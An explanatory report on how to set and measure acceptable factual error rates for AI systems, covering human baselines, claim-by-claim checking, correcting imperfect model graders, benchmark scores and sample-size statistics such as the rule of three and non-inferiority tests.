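Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026), in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, asked 3,000 American adults to choose between pairs of imaginary visits in which AI diagnosed a rash. People were 19.1 percentage points more likely to choose a visit if the AI matched a general practitioner than if it was worse than one. The increase over the same baseline was 24.8 points if the AI matched a specialist and 32.5 if it beat one. More than half of the total gain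 therefore came from matching a general practitioner.

The strictest demands appear in research on self-driving cars. Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, surveyed 499 people, whom Insurance Journal (2018) describes as a convenience sample of residents of Tianjin, China. Half accepted or rejected various death rates for human-driven cars, and the other half did so for self-driving cars. The researchers found that self-driving cars would have to be four to five times as safe as human-driven cars to be accepted by the same share of people.

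Liu, Wang and Vincent, in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, found much the same ratio in South Korea, but their data also show that such surveys are a poor guide to the risk people will tolerate. Half of the Korean respondents would accept at most one death a year per 100,000 people from human driving, when the actual rate was 8.5. In China, the actual rate was about 90 times the most that half of the respondents would accept. People keep using roads that they call unacceptably dangerous, so the limits they give in surveys reflect the risk they would like.

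Some of this strictness has little to do with machines. Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) found in *How safe is safe enough?* that only 11% of Americans would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than the average driver. But the median respondent believed that 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did, so many were comparing the car with an inflated view of their own driving. Respondents who were asked about human taxi drivers also set demanding standards, although they were somewhat more lenient when the safety level was high.

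### Reasons to be stricter

A preference for safer machines justifies a stricter error limit only if there is a good reason for it. In *Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography*, Swedish women said that they would forgive a radiologist's missed cancer more readily than an AI's, because it is human to make mistakes. Two of them gave the more substantial reason that one radiologist can miss only a few cancers a day, while a flaw in an AI system can cause the same error at every hospital that uses it.

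If an AI has the same error rate as humans, relying on it everywhere doesn't increase the expected number of mistakes, but it does make second opinions less useful. Suppose a clinician misses 5% of tumours and the patient sees another who is equally good. If their errors are independent, both miss the tumour in 0.25% of cases. If both clinics rely on the same AI, which also misses 5% of tumours and reads the same scan the same way each time, the risk stays at 5%. The AI's miss rate would have to be 20 times lower to protect the patient as well as two independent clinicians do.

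A stricter limit is reasonable where one system replaces many independent judgements, because the system can repeat the same error across many cases. But it may be easier to have a person or a different model give a second opinion than to meet that limit. A developer who finds a repeated error can also fix it everywhere at once, though someone has to look for it first. Lenskjold and colleagues point out that approved medical AI is usually locked, meaning it doesn't learn from use, so it will misread the same X-ray on day 100 as it did on day one.

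AI errors can also be harder to catch, because they can be fluent and unlike the errors people have learned to look for. If reviewers catch 80% of human errors, a 5% error rate leaves 1% uncaught. If they catch only 60% of the AI's errors, its error rate has to be 2.5% to leave the same 1%. This justifies a stricter limit only as far as the AI's errors are harder to catch, and some are easy, such as an invented court case that a reviewer can look up. Unfamiliar errors can even help a team, because a clinician and an AI that misread different scans can correct each other.

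Professionals in particular worry that nobody can be held responsible when AI makes a mistake. In the survey by Canagarajah and colleagues, 70% of respondents ranked medical liability among their top three concerns about AI. A lower error rate doesn't solve this, because it doesn't help the patients who are still harmed and have nobody to compensate them. The direct remedy is to decide in advance who pays for a mistake and who must explain it. Until that is decided, there is a good case for having an outside body set a stricter limit, because a deployer that doesn't pay for its errors has little reason to prevent them.

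Consent matters too. Someone who asks a chatbot about a recipe has chosen to use it, while a tenant whose landlord screens applications with AI has not. Liu and colleagues cite earlier research showing that people accept less risk from technologies they regard as new or outside their control. Without someone's agreement, gains for others can't justify making that person worse off. The French decree reflects this concern by naming third parties, who never bought a ticket. But lack of choice can't by itself explain why AI should do better than people, because patients seldom choose their radiologist either. Offering a human alternative would address the lack of consent more directly than lowering the error rate, provided it doesn't involve a much longer wait.

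Another reason for a stricter standard is doubt about the AI's reported error rate. Liu and colleagues told 292 Chinese students that either a taxi driver or a self-driving car was as safe as the average human driver. The students accepted less risk from the car, and lower trust explained the difference better than fear did. Some distrust is sensible when a system has a short record, because its true error rate may be higher than the rate measured in tests. That justifies a safety margin that shrinks as evidence accumulates, rather than a permanently stricter standard.

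### Reasons not to wait

People continue to make mistakes while regulators wait for a better machine. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) summarises *The Enemy of Good*, in which Nidhi Kalra and David Groves modelled how such a delay would affect deaths on American roads. In one scenario, self-driving cars go on sale in 2020, when they are 10% safer than the average driver, and improve to about 90% safer by 2035. By 2070 they save 1.1 million lives, compared with 580,000 if regulators hold them back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect. Across 500 scenarios, early introduction always saved more lives in the long term.

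The same reasoning applies to the hospital with a 10% error rate. Suppose it reads 10,000 scans a month. An AI with an 8% error rate is available now, and one with a 4% error rate will arrive in a year. Waiting for the better system would mean 200 extra errors a month, or 2,400 over the year. The hospital could use the first system and then replace it, so waiting makes sense only if early use would do lasting damage, for example by leading the hospital to dismiss clinicians it would later need.

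This is an argument against demanding near-perfection, but it doesn't justify using a system that is worse than people. An AI with a 12% error rate would add 200 errors a month. RAND's result also depends partly on cars improving faster as they drive more miles. Crashes are obvious, but bad advice often goes unnoticed, so a chatbot's developer may learn less from deploying it. A hospital can also test an AI before anyone acts on its readings, by comparing them with those of clinicians.

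Public reaction complicates the argument further. If only 11% of people will ride in a slightly safer car, approving it early will save fewer lives at first. Kalra herself warned that a backlash after a crash could halt the industry, and thought the right threshold probably lay between just better than average and nearly perfect. (Her husband ran a company that developed autonomous vehicles. RAND disclosed this and said that he had no influence on the study.)

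For many people, the alternative to AI is no help at all. Bracic and colleagues give the example of an AI tool that lets technicians diagnose diabetic eye disease in patients who have trouble seeing a specialist. Suppose 1,000 people with worrying symptoms can't see a doctor, and 40% of them would make the wrong decision alone, compared with 15% using AI and 8% with a doctor's advice. If the AI were withheld because it didn't match the doctor's error rate, 250 more of them would make the wrong decision. Wu and colleagues' tests of an imaginary adviser that never recommended anything also support using an imperfect tool when the alternative is no help.

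The French rail guide rejects a similar argument. A new tram may save lives by drawing people out of cars, but STRMTG doesn't let its builder count those lives in its favor, because doing so would inevitably lower the safety of future systems. AI poses the same danger, since a clinic can use a tool approved for people without a doctor as a reason not to hire one. The best answer is to restrict the looser limit to an intended use in which people really lack an alternative, and to review it when access improves. The "no help" baseline also needs measuring, because some people would have asked a pharmacist or a relative without the tool, and false reassurance can be worse than no answer.

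### What makes a human baseline fair

A careless measurement of human error can make any of these standards too lax. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) reports that Microsoft's diagnostic system got 80% to 85.5% of difficult cases from a medical journal right, depending on its settings, while 21 generalist physicians averaged 20%. The physicians weren't allowed to use search engines or reference works, and at work they could have referred such cases to specialists. If a hospital used the physicians' score as its baseline, an AI could get 80% of these cases wrong and still count as no worse than a doctor.

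Other parts of the study were fairer. The physicians and the AI requested information in the same way, and the same automated grader marked both, with physicians checking a sample of its marks. The researchers also recorded the cost of the tests each ordered. OpenAI's o3 model, used alone, reached 78.6% accuracy at $7,850 per case, compared with $2,963 for the physicians. Microsoft's system reached 79.9% at $2,397, so extra spending doesn't explain its lead over the physicians.

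A fair comparison gives people the time, records and tools they would have at work. Many published human baselines don't state these conditions. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 reports on tests of AI models that interpret images. Only 49 gave a human baseline, and only one of those stated a time limit. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities, lists what developers should report about a human baseline: how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited, what resources they could use and how their test differed from the AI's. Anyone setting an error limit could ask for the same information.

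The same graders should mark the AI's work and the humans' work, without knowing which is which. Even then, experts may disagree about what counts as an error. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) describes an audit of 124 urology consultations in which three urologists reached only slight to fair agreement on which of an AI auditor's warnings were meaningful. The auditor's measured accuracy therefore depended on whose judgement was used as the reference. The paper recommends that several clinicians rate the same cases independently and that evaluators decide in advance how to resolve disagreements.

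The human baseline should include ordinary practitioners as well as experts, and enough of them to show how much they vary. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) tested physicians in one room under common instructions, with an independent observer. This controlled the conditions well, but there were only eight physicians (five specialists and three trainees), all recruited through professional contacts. In a group that small, one physician's unusually good or bad day could noticeably shift the average.

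The spread also affects how best to use a system that passes. Suppose the hospital's AI gets 9% of scans wrong. If it replaced all five clinicians, the hospital's error rate would fall from their mean of 10% to 9%. But three of the five are more accurate than the AI, so if it took over only the scans of the two weakest, the error rate would fall to 7.2%.

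## How is a factual error rate measured before deployment?

To find out whether an AI system meets an error limit, evaluators ask it a set of questions, mark its answers and count the errors. The choice of questions and the choice of who marks the answers can each determine whether the system passes.

### Designing the test

Evaluators start from the intended use, because it determines which questions belong in the test. The shop in the earlier examples might approve its chatbot to answer questions about orders, returns and products, and to pass legal complaints to staff. Its test should then include some legal complaints, to check that the chatbot passes them on.

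The best test questions are ones that people have already asked. A shop that already answers customer messages can draw a random sample of them, keeping the spelling mistakes and missing details. A new service has to guess what people will ask, and should replace its guesses with real questions after a small trial. Questions that staff write from memory are often too easy, because staff know the right product names and what the files contain.

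A random sample will include few of the rare questions where a mistake could be dangerous. If 1% of the shop's questions concern product safety, a sample of 1,000 will include only about ten. The shop can instead test 500 safety questions and 500 others, then weight the results by how common each kind is. Suppose the chatbot gets 8% of the safety questions and 2% of the others wrong. The unweighted average is 5%, but customers would experience an error rate of 0.01 × 8% + 0.99 × 2%, or about 2.1%. The safety questions need their own limit, because the overall rate would be only about 3% even if the chatbot got every one of them wrong.

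Experts should write the reference answers before they see the chatbot's, so that a fluent reply can't influence them. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google built four factuality tests. For questions about images, annotators listed the facts a satisfactory answer must include and other relevant facts it could include. For questions that require a web search, three people checked each reference answer, and the researchers kept only questions whose answer all three considered correct, unique and unlikely to change within five years. The shop can't be so selective, because its customers ask about prices and policies that change every few months. It has to date its reference answers and update them.

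The evaluators then ask the finished product the questions, using the same instructions, files and search tools that customers will use. They should ask each question several times because language models can answer the same question differently. Suppose the chatbot always gets 160 of 200 questions right and gets each of the other 40 wrong one time in five. Its error rate is 4%, and a single run would reveal about eight errors. The shop might fix those eight and never learn about the other 32. The evaluators still need a wide range of questions, because repeated runs only cover the same 200.

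Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* reflects this tradeoff. The company runs its 3,000-question test of factual recall once, but it runs 80 data-analysis tasks five times each and gives credit for a task only if all five attempts succeed. A model with a 95% chance of success on each attempt would score about 77%.

### Checking claim by claim

A long answer can be partly right, so evaluators often split it into claims and check each one. FActScore, which Sewon Min and colleagues introduced in 2023, is an influential version of this method. A language model breaks a text into short statements that each contain one fact, and a person or another model checks each statement against a trusted source. The score is the share of statements that the source supports. In the researchers' tests, biographies written by ChatGPT scored 58% when Wikipedia was the source.

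FActScore measures only the claims a model makes, so it can't detect omissions. SAFE, which researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere published in 2024, checks claims with Google searches. It also measures how many correct facts an answer gives compared with how many a reader would want. VeriScore, from the same year, skips statements that nobody can verify, such as opinions.

The measured error rate depends on the rule for splitting an answer into claims. In the earlier reply about the leaking kettle, three of the five claims were false. A grader could split the false claim about the Lifetime Boil guarantee into three (that the scheme exists, that it covers the heating element and that it lasts ten years), which would raise the error rate from 60% to 71%. Evaluators therefore need to set the rule before the test and use it for every system they compare.

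Evaluators also have to decide what to check the claims against. If they use supplied documents, the grader has all the evidence and can mark each claim as supported, contradicted or not found. *When Citations Mislead?* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) tested how well language models do this with 3,396 statements about New York court decisions. The best models were right up to 97% of the time, but models accepted some unsupported statements even when they had the full decision. Models found it harder to detect missing support than a contradiction, probably because a grader can find a contradiction in one passage but has to read everything to confirm that a fact is absent. The models did worst on invented but plausible citations.

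That 97% may not carry over to a working product. The researchers created three quarters of the test statements to be refuted or unsupported. Most claims in a good product are right, so a grader's false alarms would distort the measured error rate much more.

Checking claims against the world is harder, because the evidence may be missing, outdated or in dispute. Cheng and colleagues told annotators to mark an answer as inaccurate if reliable sources contradicted it, if sources disagreed or if the annotators found no support for it online. This rule is sensible for choosing test questions, but using it to measure an error rate would count some true but obscure claims as errors.

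As the kettle reply showed, a claim can match the shop's files and still be false. The shop therefore needs to check replies against its files, which tests only the chatbot, and against the world, which also tests the files. A model can improve on one kind of check without improving on the other. In results that Cheng and colleagues published in December 2025, Gemini 3 Pro answered 76.4% of questions correctly from memory, up from 63.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but scored 69.0% on answering from supplied documents, down from 74.2%.

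### People and models as graders

Experts usually decide whether a claim is wrong and, separately, how much harm it could do. Because they can disagree, as the urologists in the audit described earlier did, at least two should mark the same answers independently. A third can then settle any disagreements, a step called adjudication. Evaluators should report how often the experts agreed before adjudication, since it produces a verdict even when a question has no clear answer.

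The percentage of answers on which two graders agree can be misleading when errors are rare. Two graders who each flag 5% of answers at random will agree on 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%, of them. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the greatest possible agreement beyond chance. If two graders who each flag 5% of answers agree on 96% of them, kappa is (0.96 − 0.905)/(1 − 0.905), or 0.58, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

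Few organisations can afford to have experts mark tens of thousands of claims, so language models do much of the grading. For questions that test memory, Cheng and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro grade each answer three times and averaged the grades. Since a model might favour answers from its own family, they compared its grades with those of a panel of models from Google, OpenAI and xAI, and the ranking stayed the same. This supports the ranking but doesn't show that the error rates are accurate, because a grader that misses half of every model's errors can still rank the models correctly.

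The automatic grader for image questions flagged 78.3% of the items in which human annotators had found a contradiction and passed 82.3% of those in which they had found none. At that rate, it would flag about 18% of items even for a model that never contradicted the facts.

### Correcting for an imperfect grader

A grader's sensitivity is the share of wrong answers it flags, and its specificity is the share of right answers it passes. Evaluators can estimate both by having experts mark a sample of the same answers, called a calibration set. They can then correct the flagged rate with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it from the two ways an answer can get flagged. If the true error rate is *r*, then

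flagged rate = sensitivity × *r* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *r*).

The first term covers wrong answers that the grader catches, and the second covers right answers that it flags by mistake. Solving for *r* gives

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose a grader flags 6% of all answers as wrong. It flags 80% of the answers that are wrong (its sensitivity) and passes 97% of those that are right (its specificity). The true error rate is then (0.06 − 0.03)/(0.80 − 0.03), or about 3.9%. Out of 1,000 answers, 39 are wrong and the grader flags 31 of them, but it also flags 29 of the 961 right answers. With a limit of 5%, the system would fail on the raw rate of 6% but pass on the corrected rate.

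The correction is only as good as the estimates of sensitivity and specificity. In each row below, the grader flags 6% of answers.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Corrected error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 97% | 3.9% |
| 70% | 97% | 4.5% |
| 90% | 97% | 3.4% |
| 80% | 95% | 1.3% |
| 80% | 99% | 6.3% |

Specificity matters far more than sensitivity here because right answers greatly outnumber wrong ones. If the evaluators' estimate of specificity is off by two percentage points, a system that meets the 5% limit can appear to fail, or one that exceeds it can appear to pass. If the estimated specificity is 97% and the grader flags fewer than 3% of answers, the corrected error rate is negative, a sign that the estimates are too imprecise to measure such a low rate. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), the correction also becomes unstable when the grader is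 barely better than chance, because the denominator is then small.

The final result therefore has to include the uncertainty in these estimates. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) shows one way to do this, in a study where a model judged whether pairs of comments on scientific papers were similar. On the calibration set, the model identified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The researchers recalculated the corrected rate 10,000 times, each time randomly redrawing the papers and the two accuracy figures, and used the spread of results as a confidence interval. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives another method for calculating such an interval and a way to build the calibration set that narrows it.

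The correction also assumes that the grader is as accurate on the test as it was on the calibration set. The study of reviews calibrated its grader on pairs involving AI reviewers, then also used it on pairs of human reviewers. The researchers thought it plausible that the grader was equally accurate on both, but they did not test this. A shop would make a similar assumption if it calibrated a grader on its old chatbot's answers and then used it to approve a new chatbot whose mistakes were subtler.

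Some graders miss so many errors that their results are almost useless. *Catching One in Five* (2026) found that a model grading AI agents that handled transactions in a live system detected only about a fifth of the error patterns. If a grader flagged a fifth of wrong answers and no correct ones, a flagged rate of 2% would mean a true error rate of 10%. The paper concludes that a flagged rate near zero from such a grader gives no information about the true rate unless people also check some of the answers.

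Prediction-powered inference combines many machine grades with a few human ones in a different way. It starts from the error rate that experts find in a random sample, then uses the machine's grades to adjust for the luck of the draw. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* gives the formula for a refined version called PPI++, which amounts to

estimate = experts' error rate in the sample + λ × (flagged rate elsewhere − flagged rate in the sample).

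Suppose experts find errors in 4.4% of 500 answers. The machine flags 6.8% of the same 500 and 6% of 10,000 others, which suggests that the sample contains slightly more than its share of bad answers. With a weight λ of 0.5, the estimate is 4.4% + 0.5 × (6% − 6.8%), or 4%. The best λ depends on how closely the machine's grades match the experts', and a λ of zero leaves out the machine's grades. For a machine with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 97%, the best λ in this example is about 0.5, and the 500 expert grades then give roughly the same precision as 800 would without the machine.

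With prediction-powered inference, a poor grader makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, as long as the experts grade a random sample. However, every new system needs its own expert grades, whereas the Rogan–Gladen correction can reuse an old calibration set if the grader's accuracy hasn't changed. Prediction-powered inference is the better choice for someone approving a single product for a risky use, because getting a few hundred expert grades is a small burden compared with the risk of assuming the grader's accuracy hasn't changed.

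### Reporting errors, omissions and abstentions separately

A single accuracy score can hide differences that matter to whoever sets the acceptable error rate. The FACTS test on images scores each response separately for covering the essential facts and for avoiding contradictions, and counts it as accurate only if it passes both.

| | Free of contradictions | Covers the essential facts | Passes both |
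|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 68.4% | 46.1% |
| GPT-5 | 64.7% | 59.9% | 44.1% |

GPT-5 and Gemini have similar overall scores, but GPT-5 contradicted the facts less often and Gemini left out less. GPT-5 would be the better choice where false statements do the most harm, and Gemini where missing warnings do. The separate scores for contradictions and omissions don't measure how serious each error is. One response in the test covered all four essential facts about a mural but failed because it gave the wrong colour and position for the artist's name.

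Abstentions also need their own figure, because a model that gets fewer questions right can still get fewer wrong. On the FACTS test of memory, Gemini 3 Pro came first, with 76.4% of questions right and about 22% wrong. GPT-5 mini came second to last with 16.0% right, but it got only about 16% wrong because it abstained on 67.6%.

### What general benchmarks measure

Organisations that don't run their own test often rely on published scores from general factuality benchmarks. These scores have different denominators, so they don't estimate the same error rate.

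| Test | Task | Score | Denominator |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Omniscience v1.1, accuracy | Recall facts on 42 topics | 79% right (Claude Fable 5.2) | All 3,000 questions |
| AA-Omniscience v1.1, hallucination rate | Recall facts on 42 topics | 4% (Gemini 4 Carbon) | Questions the model did not get right |
| SimpleQA Verified | Recall short facts | 72.1% right (Gemini 3 Pro) | All 1,000 questions |
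| FACTS Search | Find facts with a search tool | 83.8% right (Gemini 3 Pro) | All 1,884 questions |
| FACTS Grounding | Write long answers from a supplied document | 76.2% accurate (GPT-5.2) | All responses |
| FACTS Multimodal | Answer questions about images | 46.9% accurate (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | All responses |

The AA-Omniscience scores are the best that Artificial Analysis lists for late 2026. The other scores are older, and newer models may well do better. Google DeepMind (2025) reported the SimpleQA Verified result, up from 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The FACTS Search score comes from Cheng and colleagues, and a 2026 newsletter by Doroshenko lists the leaders on the other two FACTS tests.

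Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives hallucination rates from 22% to 94% across 26 models. These figures come from the original AA-Omniscience, which calculates the rate only over the questions that a model did not answer correctly. Readers could easily mistake them for the share of all answers that are wrong. A model that answers 90% of questions correctly and gets nine tenths of the rest wrong has a rate of 90%, although it gets only 9% of all questions wrong. One that answers 20% correctly and gets 22% of the rest wrong has a much lower rate, 22%, but gets more of all questions wrong, 17.6%.

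The report's list of highlights adds to the confusion by putting the range under a heading about models that struggle to tell knowledge from belief, next to results from KaBLE, an unrelated test of that ability. The body of the report attributes the range correctly. It also gives fabrication rates of 1.8% to 5.4% for the top 15 models on a test of summarising news articles, and states that the two scales aren't directly comparable. The 22% isn't comparable with the current low of 4% either, because Artificial Analysis has since halved the number of questions and removed those that had become too easy.

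### Why a general score can't set a field's limit

Benchmark designers choose hard questions to tell good models apart. For the FACTS test of memory, Cheng and colleagues started with questions that people commonly search for, favoured those on the least popular topics and kept only the ones that five open-weight models had all got wrong. A model's 22% error rate on such questions is a poor guide to its error rate on ordinary ones. If a tenth of users' questions were that hard and the model got 1% of the rest wrong, its overall error rate would be 3.1%.

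The same questions are easier than real ones in other ways. Each has a single short answer that doesn't change, and the researchers removed questions with several parts or disputed answers. Customers and patients leave out details, ask several things at once and believe things that aren't true. A model that recalls obscure facts well may still fail to ask which kettle a customer has. Benchmarks also give every error the same weight, including a wrong answer to a FACTS question that asks for the sum of three boxers' birth years.

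Small changes in wording can change a score substantially. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified*, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of the questions when given no further instructions, while Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. In August 2026 Epoch began telling models, "This is a guessing game, not a test," and asking for their best guess. The average share of questions that models declined fell from 15% to under 1%. This gives a fairer comparison of what models know, but the resulting error rates don't apply to products that are allowed to decline. A shop should test its product with the product's real instructions and several phrasings of each question, including clumsy ones.

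A measured error rate can also be too low because the model was trained on the test questions, which is called contamination. If a model has memorised the answers to a fifth of a test and gets 10% of the remaining questions wrong, its measured error rate is 8%. Epoch AI suspects contamination in Qwen3-Max-Instruct's score on SimpleQA Verified. To reduce the risk, Google keeps some of the FACTS questions private. Artificial Analysis dropped 600 published questions from AA-Omniscience and compared the new public questions with the private ones across 86 models. Scores on the two sets differed by an average of 0.2 points when the new version came out, so a model that later does much better on the public set was probably trained on it.

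A shop can contaminate its own test without training a model. If staff adjust the chatbot's instructions until it passes a 500-question test, its score on those questions no longer predicts how it will handle new ones. Staff can use those questions for development, but the final test needs questions that nobody working on the chatbot has seen.

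## How many test cases does it take to show that a limit is met?

Suppose the shop sets a limit of 1% on answers that contain a serious error. It tests its chatbot on 500 new questions and finds four such answers, a rate of 0.8%. The chatbot's true error rate may still exceed the limit, because a chatbot that makes serious errors in 1.5% of its answers would make four or fewer in a test of this size about 13% of the time.

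The shop therefore has to compare the limit with the upper confidence bound, the highest true error rate still compatible with the results. At 95% confidence, a chatbot whose true error rate equals the bound would make this few errors, or fewer, in only 5% of such tests. For four errors in 500 answers, the bound is 1.8%, which is above the limit, so the chatbot fails. It would have passed with one error or none.

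According to *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), proposed guidelines from NIST, the American standards agency, and the Canadian AI Safety Institute call for evaluators to report confidence intervals, but common ways of calculating them can be very inaccurate in small tests. One of these, the bootstrap, estimates uncertainty by redrawing the test answers at random. If all the answers are right, every redrawn set is error-free too, so the bootstrap puts the upper bound on the error rate at 0%.

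### The rule of three

The correct bound is easiest to derive for a test without errors. By the formula used earlier for claims, *n* independent answers with an error rate of *p* are all right with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *n* gives

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*).

Since ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small, *n* is about 3/*p*. By the same approximation, called the rule of three, the upper bound after *n* error-free cases is about 3/*n*. Changing the 5% to 50% or 1% gives the number of cases needed for 50% or 99% confidence.

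| Limit | 50% confidence | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 69 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,995 | 4,603 |

Medicine has used the rule for decades. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons reporting keyhole operations with no deaths or complications. A surgeon who has done 30 operations without complications can rule out only complication rates above roughly 10%. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same reasoning to tests that try to provoke harmful answers from AI models. If a model gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts, the upper bound on its rate of harmful answers is 0.57%, or one in 174. If it gives none to 2,100 prompts, the upper bound is 0.14%.

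Anyone using the rule needs to know how many cases the test included. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that a developer's reported failure rate of 0%, without the number of cases or the rounding convention, doesn't even establish that there were no failures. Four errors in 1,000 answers also round to 0% to the nearest whole percent.

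A system that passes at 95% confidence may have less than a 95% chance of meeting the limit. Suppose developers submit 100 systems to the 299-case test, 80 with an error rate just above 1% and 20 with an error rate of 0.1%. About four of the bad systems and 15 of the good ones will pass, so about a fifth of the approved systems will exceed the limit.

Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, argue for including background knowledge in the calculation instead of relying on a cautious bound. That makes sense for a hospital with good records on similar systems. It is riskier when the background knowledge comes from the company selling the system, and then the test should be large enough to show that the limit is met without it.

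### Failing good systems and passing bad ones

A test that allows no errors needs the fewest cases to show that a system meets a limit, but it also fails many systems that meet it. Factories face the same problem when they inspect a sample from a batch of goods. They use acceptance sampling, which sets both the number of items to inspect and the number of defects to allow. Under each plan below, a system with an error rate exactly at the 1% limit has a 5% chance of passing.

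| Errors allowed | Cases | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.5% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% | 92% |
| 5 | 1,049 | 57% | 99.9% |
| 12 | 1,941 | 82% | almost 100% |

A test can harm the public by passing a bad system, or the developer by failing a good one. With 299 cases, a system that makes half as many errors as the limit allows still fails 78% of the time. The developer can reduce that risk without making the public less safe, either by paying for a larger test or by building a much better system. Lowering the required confidence level would also help the developer, but it would let more bad systems pass, so the developer shouldn't choose that level.

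Fields differ in the confidence they require. Kalra and Paddock note in *Driving to Safety* that carmakers sometimes use 50% confidence for vehicle components. At 50%, a system exactly at the limit passes half the time.

Kaur bases the strength of evidence required on how bad each mistake would be. If approving an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as needlessly delaying a safe one, and the two are equally likely beforehand, the test has to cut the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of 100. If unsafe means a 1% rate of harmful answers and safe means 0.5%, that takes 915 error-free cases. Passing the 299-case test cuts the odds by a factor of only about 4.5, because a safe model would often fail it too.

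### Testing against people

When the limit is a human baseline, the AI's error rate and the human error rate are both uncertain. A non-inferiority test checks that the AI is not worse than people by more than a margin fixed in advance. The AI passes if the upper confidence bound on the difference between the two rates (AI minus human) is below the margin.

Suppose a hospital expects clinicians and the AI each to misread 5% of scans and will accept a difference of up to 2 percentage points. It wants at most a 2.5% chance of passing an AI that is 2 points worse, and an 80% chance (the test's power) of passing one that is equally good. The number of scans in each group is approximately

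*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*<sub>H</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>H</sub>) + *p*<sub>A</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>A</sub>)] / (margin − (*p*<sub>A</sub> − *p*<sub>H</sub>))².

1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution values for the 2.5% and the 80%. If both error rates are 5%, *n* is 7.85 × 0.095/0.0004, or about 1,860 scans per group. In a test of that size, the AI passes if its observed error rate is no more than about 0.6 percentage points above the clinicians'.

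| Change to the example | Scans per group |
|---|---|
| No change | 1,860 |
| The margin is 1 point | 7,460 |
| The AI's true error rate is 4% | 750 |
| The AI's true error rate is 6% | 8,150 |

The hospital needs fewer scans if the clinicians and the AI read the same ones. If their errors are independent, it needs about 1,860 scans in total. If they tend to misread the same scans, so that exactly one of them is wrong on only 5% of scans, it needs about 980.

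The margin matters as much as the limit. A margin of two points would allow the AI to make 40% more errors than the clinicians. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), a comparison of language models with human annotators, also uses a two-point margin, because its researchers considered smaller differences negligible for that task. Mislabelling a pronoun is much less serious than misreading a scan, so the hospital can't simply adopt the same margin.

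A wide non-inferiority margin can make a weak result look reassuring. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025) reports that a panel of language models was non-inferior to a single physician at checking whether medical summaries contained key facts. For one summary system, the panel's agreement with a group of seven physicians was 2 points higher than the single physician's. But the 95% confidence interval ran from 11 points worse to 15 points better, so the margin must have been wider than 11 points.

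The hospital can base its margin on the cost of errors. If an error costs $1,000 and the AI saves $10 per scan, one extra error per 100 scans cancels the saving, so the margin should be below 1 percentage point. Patients or a regulator should have a say in that calculation, since the hospital keeps the saving.

Error rates can also rise over successive replacements if the hospital compares each new AI with the one it replaces. From a 5% baseline, a 2-point margin permits error rates of 7%, 9% and then 11%. An AI that is a full 2 points worse rarely passes, but one that is 1 point worse than a 5% baseline passes a test of 1,860 scans per group about 27% of the time. The hospital can prevent this drift by keeping the original baseline or by setting a fixed limit on the error rate alongside the non-inferiority test.

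### Clusters, subgroups and second attempts

These calculations assume independent cases, but claims in the same answer tend to be right or wrong together. Kaur gives the standard correction, which divides the number of cases by the design effect,

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ,

where *m* is the number of cases in each cluster and ρ measures how strongly they are correlated, from 0 (independent) to 1 (all right or all wrong together). Suppose the shop checks 3,000 claims in 300 answers of ten claims each. If ρ is 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, and the test contains about as much information as 1,580 independent claims.

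If the shop finds no errors, it can't estimate ρ from the results. *Absence of Fluoride Varnish–Related Adverse Events in Caries Prevention Trials* had the same limitation, since the children had received several applications of varnish with no reported harm, so it calculated the upper bound for correlations of 0, 0.5 and 1. For the shop's 3,000 error-free claims, these correlations give upper bounds of about 0.1%, 0.55% and 1%. Kaur warns that the correction is only approximate and recommends modelling the clustering directly where it matters. The shop can avoid the problem by counting answers with at least one error, which is also closer to what customers experience.

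Repeated answers to one prompt form clusters too. Kaur cites Anthropic's report on its Claude 2 model, which had four harmful results on 328 prompts. The company sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but counted results by prompt, not by response. Readers therefore can't tell from the published figures what share of responses were harmful, which is what matters to someone receiving a response.

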